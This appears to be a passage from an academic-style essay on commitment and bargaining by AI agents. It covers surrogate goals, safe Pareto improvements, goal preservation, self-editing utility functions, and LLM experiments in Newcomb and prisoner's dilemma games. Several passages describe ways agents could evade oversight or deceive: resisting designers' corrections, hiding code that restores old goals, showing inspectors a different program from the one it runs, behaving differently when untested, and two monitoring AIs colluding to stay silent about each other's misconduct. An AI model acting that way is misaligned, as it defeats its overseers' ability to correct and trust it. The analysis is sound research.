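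In an example from *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026), a rival threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob tells the agent who bargains for him to treat a threat to burn $100 as if it were just as bad. The paper reports some success in getting language models to treat the two kinds of threat alike. Suppose the advertisements would cost Bob $1,000 and his agent refuses 30% of such threats. If the rival always carries out the refused threats, Bob's expected loss from the advertisements is $300. If the rival threatens to burn money instead, Bob avoids that loss, and the rival has the same 70% chance of success at the same expense. Bob still loses his market 70% of the time, because the surrogate goal makes failed threats harmless to him but doesn't make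 threats less likely to work.

For this to work, the rival must believe that Bob's agent really cares about burnt money. Baumann notes that it is easier to announce a surrogate goal before adopting it. Once someone has the goal, they have a reason to hide it, because nobody can threaten a goal they don't know about.

The new threat should also be about as attractive to the threatener as the old one. Making platinum spheres is legal, unlike making death threats, so Alice's change might bring her more threats. If the new threat is harder to make, the threatener loses by the change and might punish her for it by harming what she originally valued. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, adds that only the threatener may know how much he would lose by carrying out each threat. And if he is exactly indifferent between the two threats, he may keep threatening the original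 target. To prevent this, Bob could tell his agent to give in to threats of advertising slightly less often, though this would change how the agent treats rivals who have never heard of the arrangement.

Alice's new preferences also give her a reason to change again. She now dreads the sphere, so she would like to deflect threats from it to something else, or to stop caring about it. Yudkowsky considered this a fatal flaw. Baumann suggests that she could also value keeping her new preferences, but is not sure how an agent would do this without blocking changes it might later need.

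### When both sides accept a safer game

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) work out a version of this idea in which both sides change. Two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each leaves the decision to a commission of experts. A country can demand the desert or not, and either way it normally raises an army, because an unarmed country could be invaded. If both demand the desert, they go to war.

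The countries could tell their commissions to act without armies, and to treat a clash between unarmed leaders as if it were as bad as war.

| | Both demand | One demands (its payoff first) | Neither demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| With armies | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Without armies, as the commissions must value it | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Without armies, in reality | 1, 1 | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The commissions see the same numbers as before, so they should make the same choices. Whatever those choices are, neither country ends up worse off, and both gain if the commissions clash. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this a safe Pareto improvement. If each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, the chance of a clash is 1 in 16. Making the clash harmless raises each country's expected payoff from 0.75 to 1.

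Tossing a coin for the prize would be simpler, but one driver may not agree to it. In chicken, as Sauerberg and Oesterheld explain, the toss is worth 3 to each driver, so a driver who expects to get 5 because the other will swerve has reason to refuse. Even a driver who doesn't expect this gains by claiming to. A safe Pareto improvement avoids this dispute because nobody has to agree on what would otherwise have happened.

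The two countries must meet several conditions before they can accept a safe Pareto improvement. Each country's instructions to its commission must apply only if the other gives matching ones, since a country that disarmed alone would invite invasion. Each must be able to check the other's instructions. Both must also believe that the commissions will ignore options that are always worse than another, and will play two games with the same structure in the same way. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, under these assumptions, the countries can reach any safe Pareto improvement through a program equilibrium, as long as the original game would have given each country at least the lowest payoff the other could force on it. The proof does not show that real negotiators satisfy the assumptions.

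The arrangement also depends on separating those who decide from those who bear the results. If the countries' own leaders chose, they would know that a clash was harmless and would make more demands. Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore look for changes that preserve the players' real incentives. In one example, they add an option to chicken that gives one driver 8 and the other nothing. Nobody would normally choose it, but it creates a larger total to share. The drivers can use it, along with side payments, to replace every payoff *v* with 0.5*v* + 2.5. A win is still worth 5, while losing rises from 1 to 3, a draw from 3 to 4, and a clash from −9 to −2. Each driver's reasons for swerving and driving on keep the same relative strength, but only if the drivers actually crash in 5 out of 12 clashes.

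Delegation does not fully remove the temptation either. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that a party who expects a safe Pareto improvement may choose a more aggressive negotiator. The other side would then take part only if doing so did not encourage higher demands, and researchers have not settled what assurance would be enough. When there are several safe Pareto improvements, the parties may also disagree about which to use. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a party can accept whichever one the other proposes, since in many bargaining problems all of them remove the conflict.

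### Commitments that can give way

Human commitments often fail under pressure, and in chicken this has some advantages. Suppose a driver who has vowed not to swerve keeps the vow with probability *h*. An uncommitted driver who knows this will swerve if *h* is above 1/6, which gives the driver who vowed an expected payoff of 3 + 2*h*. If both drivers make such vows without seeing the other's, each has an expected payoff of 3 − 12*h*².

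| Chance of keeping the vow (*h*) | Payoff against an uncommitted driver | Payoff if both have vowed unseen |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.0 | −9.0 |
| 80% | 4.6 | −4.7 |
| 50% | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| 20% | 3.4 | 2.5 |

A driver who keeps her vow only half the time does 1 worse when she would have won, but 9 better when both drivers have vowed. If a fifth of her opponents have made vows like hers, she averages 3.2, compared with 2.2 if everyone who vows always keeps the vow.

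But she would get even more, 3.6, by being unshakeable when the others are not. If everyone else who vows is unshakeable, she gets 2.4 by wavering and 2.2 by standing firm. Choosing how firm to be is therefore another game of chicken, though with much less to lose. The Center on Long-Term Risk makes a similar point about revocable demands. A bargainer could promise to withdraw her 60% demand if it conflicted with someone else's, but a rival who knew this could make a high demand and wait for her to withdraw. A proposer who can wait could exploit anger that cools in the same way.

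Renegotiation can soften a clash without either side giving up its demand. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes programs that bargain as they otherwise would, then check whether the result is a conflict. If it is, and the other side's program also renegotiates, they move to an outcome that is better for both. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, one party demands 50% and the other 80%, and their original programs would set off a doomsday device. With renegotiation, the demands are the same and the parties still end up in a struggle for control, but the device is not set off. Under certain assumptions, each party can do at least as well as if it had conceded everything the other demanded. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers some of those assumptions poorly understood, including what the parties must believe about each other.

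Weak, selective commitments may already give people some protection. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a sense of fairness and a taste for retribution commit many people to resisting manoeuvres that plainly leave them worse off, even though they could not commit to much else. Someone with greater powers of commitment would then have a reason to offer them an improvement instead of an ultimatum. Kokotajlo's evidence for the value of weak commitment is anecdotal. A friend, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless. Neither could keep the commitment, and Kokotajlo was later glad of that.

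## Would an artificial agent edit its own goals to be believed?

A program that can rewrite its own code could make a lasting change to its goals, whereas a person who resolves to be firmer may give way within a week. But the standard argument about artificial agents is that they will usually refuse to change their goals.

### Why agents protect their goals

An agent has to judge a change of goals by the goals it has now. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, describes an agent that loves books until an arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. From then on it works against everything it used to care about. An agent that foresees this will guard its utility function, the rule that scores each outcome by how much the agent wants it.

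In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) calls an agent's motive to keep its goals from changing "goal-content integrity" and considers it in one sense more basic than survival. A program that can copy itself or move to another machine need not keep any particular copy running, as long as something goes on pursuing its goal. The argument applies only to final goals, which the agent pursues for their own sake. A chess program, for example, would stop trying to control the centre of the board if it found a better way to win.

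Both writers allow exceptions. Some don't involve other agents. For example, a program might delete part of its utility function to save memory if that part will probably never matter. The exceptions relevant to commitment arise because others respond to an agent's goals. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with the case of an agent that gives itself a desire to retaliate, even when retaliating would harm it, and reveals this to a rival to deter an attack. Bostrom describes an agent that loses good deals because nobody trusts it. It could make keeping its commitments a final goal and let its partners verify the change.

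Bostrom also considers an evidential decision theorist that adopts the goal of helping similar agents elsewhere, because doing so is evidence that they will help in return. It could get the same result by always acting as if it had that goal. An agent whose partners inspect its goals can rely on this only if they can also see that it will keep acting that way.

Omohundro calls the exceptions "odd cases". They may be rare for an agent so powerful that nobody's reaction matters to it, but an agent that buys, sells and bargains needs other people's trust every day.

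### Three ways of valuing the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turn the argument for goal preservation into mathematics. At each step, their agent acts on the world and also chooses what it will be at the next step. In one version of the model it chooses its next policy, meaning its rule for getting from past experience to acts. In the other it chooses its next utility function. It then observes what happens. Each step earns a score *u* between 0 and 1, and the agent tries to maximise

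*u*₁ + *γu*₂ + *γ*²*u*₃ + ...

where *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later scores count for less.

To estimate this sum, a self-modifying agent must settle which utility function will assign the scores and which policy will choose its later actions.

| Agent | Scores the future by | Expects later acts to follow | Attitude to editing itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have then | Its present or its future policy (the result is the same) | Seeks it |
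| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Its present policy | Indifferent |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | The policy it will really have by then | Makes only harmless edits |

Suppose a chess program finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. A hedonistic program will use the bug, because every later step then scores 1 and the discounted sum reaches its maximum of 1/(1 − *γ*), where *γ* is the discount factor. With *γ* at 0.9, that is 10, while a program that expected to score 0.6 a step by playing chess would get only 6. After the edit, the program no longer has any reason to play well.

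An ignorant program is indifferent to the edit because it assumes that it will keep choosing moves as it does now, so it might wreck its own code by accident. A realistic program foresees that the edit would leave it content but playing badly, and it counts this against the edit because it judges the outcome by its current goal of winning.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will choose optimally by its original utility function, given the acts it has actually taken. The agent may still make edits that leave its choices equally good, such as one that helps it find the same moves faster.

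### When someone else can see the edit

The proof assumes that an agent's edits to itself affect what it observes next only through its actions. Everitt and colleagues describe this as mainly a technical assumption, reasonable if the agent's internals are isolated from its environment. The assumption fails when a predictor reads the agent's code.

Suppose a purchasing agent wants only to make money for its owner. A supplier can ship it parts worth $10 now in return for a promise to pay $4 later, and no court will enforce the promise. Once the agent has the parts, paying would only lose money, so it will not pay. But if it edits its utility function so that breaking a promise counts as a $5 loss, it will pay.

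If the supplier cannot see the agent's utility function, she ships with some probability *d* whether or not the agent edits its goals. The agent can expect 10*d* dollars if it leaves its goals alone and 6*d* if it edits them, so a realistic agent leaves them alone, as the theorem implies.

Now let the supplier inspect the agent and judge correctly with probability *p* whether it will pay. She ships only if she expects payment. An edited agent gets the parts with probability *p* and can expect 6*p* dollars. An unedited one gets them only when she is wrong, and can expect 10(1 − *p*). Editing is better when

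6*p* > 10(1 − *p*), or *p* > 0.625

| Supplier's accuracy | Expected gain without the edit | Expected gain with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $5.00 | $3.00 |
| 60% | $4.00 | $3.60 |
| 75% | $2.50 | $4.50 |
| 90% | $1.00 | $5.40 |

The realistic agent judges by its original goal throughout, much as MacIntosh's test for preferences requires. It reaches the opposite conclusion because the edit now changes what the supplier does.

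An ignorant agent would edit itself too readily. It expects its present policy to choose later, so it expects to get the parts and keep the $4. It values the edit at 10*p*, so it makes the edit whenever *p* is above one half. At 60% accuracy, it expects $6 but averages $3.60, less than the $4 it would average by doing nothing.

The edit also has to last until payment is due. A realistic agent will keep it, because changing back would be a loss by its new utility function. For the same reason, MacIntosh's traveller does not turn greedy again when he reaches town. Goal preservation, which at first seemed to be an obstacle to the edit, therefore protects the supplier afterwards. A hedonistic agent would delete the new term, because the broken promise would not trouble it once the term was gone. The supplier therefore has to know how the agent evaluates the future as well as what it values.

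A realistic agent can still lose its original goal through a series of sensible edits. Suppose a chess program gains an ally by giving checkers half the weight in its utility function. A third party then offers to arrange 300 extra games of checkers if the program gives up 100 games of chess and edits itself to dislike chess. Under its current utility function, the program gains 150 and loses 50, so it accepts, even though the outcome is disastrous by its original goal. It could have prevented this by ruling out in advance any further edit that would reduce the amount of chess, but its ally might then have trusted it less.

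### What would make an edit credible?

Showing the code is the most direct method, if readers can work out what the code will do. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave language models 239 programs that play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked the models to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. This is close to what the supplier needs to know, because a program that exploits trusting partners would defect in at least one round.

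The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, judged 88% of the programs correctly after the researchers had removed the comments and disguised the class names, and 84% when they scrambled every name in the code. Models did worse with programs that act partly at random. An accuracy of 84% would be more than enough for the supplier in the example, but the test programs came from a public library whose contributors, unlike an agent that wants free parts, had no obvious reason to hide what their code would do.

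The supplier must also be sure that the code she has read is the code that will decide whether to pay her. An agent could show her one program while running another, or let a second copy with the old goals handle the money. To rule this out, someone she trusts would have to inspect or control the computer the agent runs on.

Proof that the agent cannot undo the edit would reassure her further, but such proof is hard to give because it would have to cover everything the agent can build. Omohundro argues that an intelligent system with a reason to get around a ban on editing its code will find a way. It might build a second program to do what it cannot do itself, or add a new layer of software and edit that instead.

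If the agent can undo the edit and will want to, the supplier is no better off than a driver whose passenger can stop feeling guilty at the cash machine. Before making the edit, the agent could even hide a program that restores its old goals a week later. The edited agent would not want its old goals restored, but it might not know about the program. A supplier who inspected only the agent's current goals would find nothing wrong.

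A permanent edit that reassured the supplier would also make the designers' mistakes harder to fix. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent will already resist its designers if they specified its utility function badly and want to correct it. If they meant its goals to change as it learned, it may even edit itself to stop learning.

People can judge an agent by its record of kept promises without access to its code. Software is easier to test this way than people are, because testers can put many identical copies through the same trial. If 300 copies all pay as promised, the testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate in such trials is below about 1%. But the record covers only the version that was tested, so it is weak evidence of how an agent will behave if it can rewrite itself afterwards. Even an unaltered agent may behave differently when more money is at stake, or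 when it can tell that nobody is testing it.

### Why learned systems are hard to read

Omohundro expected self-improving systems to write out their goals so that later versions would keep serving them. Language models contain no such statement. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's output improves, and no single weight holds a goal that a supplier could look up. Developers who retrain a model to keep its promises change many weights slightly. They cannot tell from the new weights alone what the model will do when it could gain by cheating.

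Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner contrast ordinary code, which people can inspect, test and sometimes formally verify, with neural network policies, where others observe only the final actions. A language model could avoid this problem by writing a short program to act on its behalf. The supplier could read that program, but she would still have to make sure the model could not replace it before payment.

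Agents may also have partial knowledge of one another. Duclaux and colleagues mention an agent that can question another model without seeing its weights, or that knows only that both come from the same company. They represent this knowledge as a probability for each program the other agent might be running, and treat how much an agent knows as a design choice.

Designers will not always want AI agents to be able to trust each other. Suppose two systems are assigned to report each other's misconduct. Each gains by reporting the other, but both do better if neither reports than if both do, so they face a prisoner's dilemma. If they can make credible promises to stay silent, they can cooperate, which harms the people who rely on the reports.

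### What language models do in Newcomb-like problems

Recent experiments are relevant to the earlier question of how language models choose when someone can predict them. They have not had models edit their own goals to win trust.

The best models understand these problems well. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, report scores on 407 multiple-choice questions about agents that face accurate predictors or near copies of themselves. These questions have objectively correct answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 98% correctly. Random guessing would score 40%, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The score excludes another 130 questions about a model's own attitudes, such as whether it recommends taking one box.

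*Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* describes an informal check in early 2026 in which seven leading models, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, all said they would take one box. When the questioner cut the $1 million prize to $1,001, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 switched to taking both boxes.

With a being that is right 99% of the time, taking one box is now worth about $991 and taking both about $1,010. Evidential decision theory favours one box only if the being's accuracy is above about 99.95%. Grok 4 calculated roughly the same values as DeepSeek but still took one box, so we can't tell from a model's answer to the standard problem which theory it follows, if any. The models also answered only a few prompts, with no money at stake, and some models' stated confidence varied with the wording.

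Training could push models towards defecting against their own copies. Suppose developers have a model play a prisoner's dilemma many times against itself, with the payoffs used earlier for Frank's model, and reinforce the attempts that score above average. If a share *c* of the attempts cooperate, a cooperating attempt averages 4*c* and a defecting one averages 4*c* + 2. Defecting scores higher whatever *c* is, so training reinforces it until all the copies defect and earn 2 each, instead of the 4 each they would earn if all cooperated.

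### How similar is the other player?

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, had nine models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. They told the models how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0% to 100%, and collected ten choices at each level. When they did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

Six of the nine models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%. They reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of its choices at 80% similarity, but in none at higher levels. GPT-4o chose erratically throughout.

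Some models treated the score as the probability *b* that the other player would make the same choice. Most often they assumed that the other player would otherwise defect. With the payoffs used above, cooperating is then worth 4*b* and defecting is worth 2, so cooperating is better when *b* is above 50%. In a few examples, models assumed that a player who did not match them would make the opposite choice. Defecting is then worth 6 − 4*b*, so the threshold rises to 75%.

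Judging from their written reasoning, the models seem to have mostly pursued their own payoffs. By another model's assessment, they rarely appealed to the players' joint welfare, and arguments that similar players will choose alike became more common as the score rose.

A model that trusts such scores may be easy to fool. Kundu and colleagues found that the Gemini and Claude models they tested responded even to similarity scores that represented only random noise. Models also tended to judge themselves highly similar to another model after reading its reasoning. A rival could exploit this by imitating the right style of reasoning, as a cheat might fake a blush, and then defecting.

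### Writing programs that the other side can read

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had the language model Kimi K2 write programs to play games on its behalf. Each program could read its opponent's code before a match. A match was ten rounds of either a prisoner's dilemma or the Coin Game, in which players collect coloured coins and harm their opponent by taking coins of the opponent's colour. After each match, both sides could rewrite their programs. The researchers ran ten series of ten matches each.

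Some agents had instructions simply to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deception, and others to deceive where it helped. The agents allowed to deceive wrote the most attempts at exploitation and were the only ones to use feints, but they did not do substantially better than their opponents. Visible code may have limited their gains from deception, though only a comparison with hidden code could establish that.

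A program in this experiment commits the model for a single match. Before the next match, the model sees its opponent's last program and can replace its own, while the model's weights stay hidden. The opponent can trust a cooperative program for ten rounds even if it has no reason to trust the model that wrote it. In Tennenholtz's program equilibrium, by contrast, the players submit their programs once and cannot revise them.

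### When would a model's anger be a commitment?

A language model can write an angry message as easily as a polite one. The angry message might win the model a better offer, as the actress's posed scowl did for her, but it is a commitment only if it makes the model more likely to carry out its threat.

Researchers could check this with the $10 ultimatum game, in which a proposer should offer $4 instead of $1 if the responder has more than a one-in-three chance of rejecting $1. Suppose a model rejects $1 in 20% of games after writing a calm message. If the rate is the same after an angry message, a well-informed proposer should ignore the anger and offer $1. If the angry message raises the rate to 60%, offering $1 earns the proposer only $3.60 on average, so he should offer $4 and keep $6.

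An angry message could partly commit a language model to a course of action, because its earlier messages influence what it writes next. A model that has announced it will walk away may be more likely to do so. But whoever runs the model can remove this commitment by deleting the message or starting a new conversation.

The same standard applies to emotion inside a model. If researchers found a pattern of activity that seemed to represent anger, they could strengthen or weaken it during the game and count the rejections. This would test more directly than the human experiments did whether the pattern affects costly choices. The proposer would still need a way to verify the pattern and assurance that the model's operator would not switch the pattern off after a low offer.
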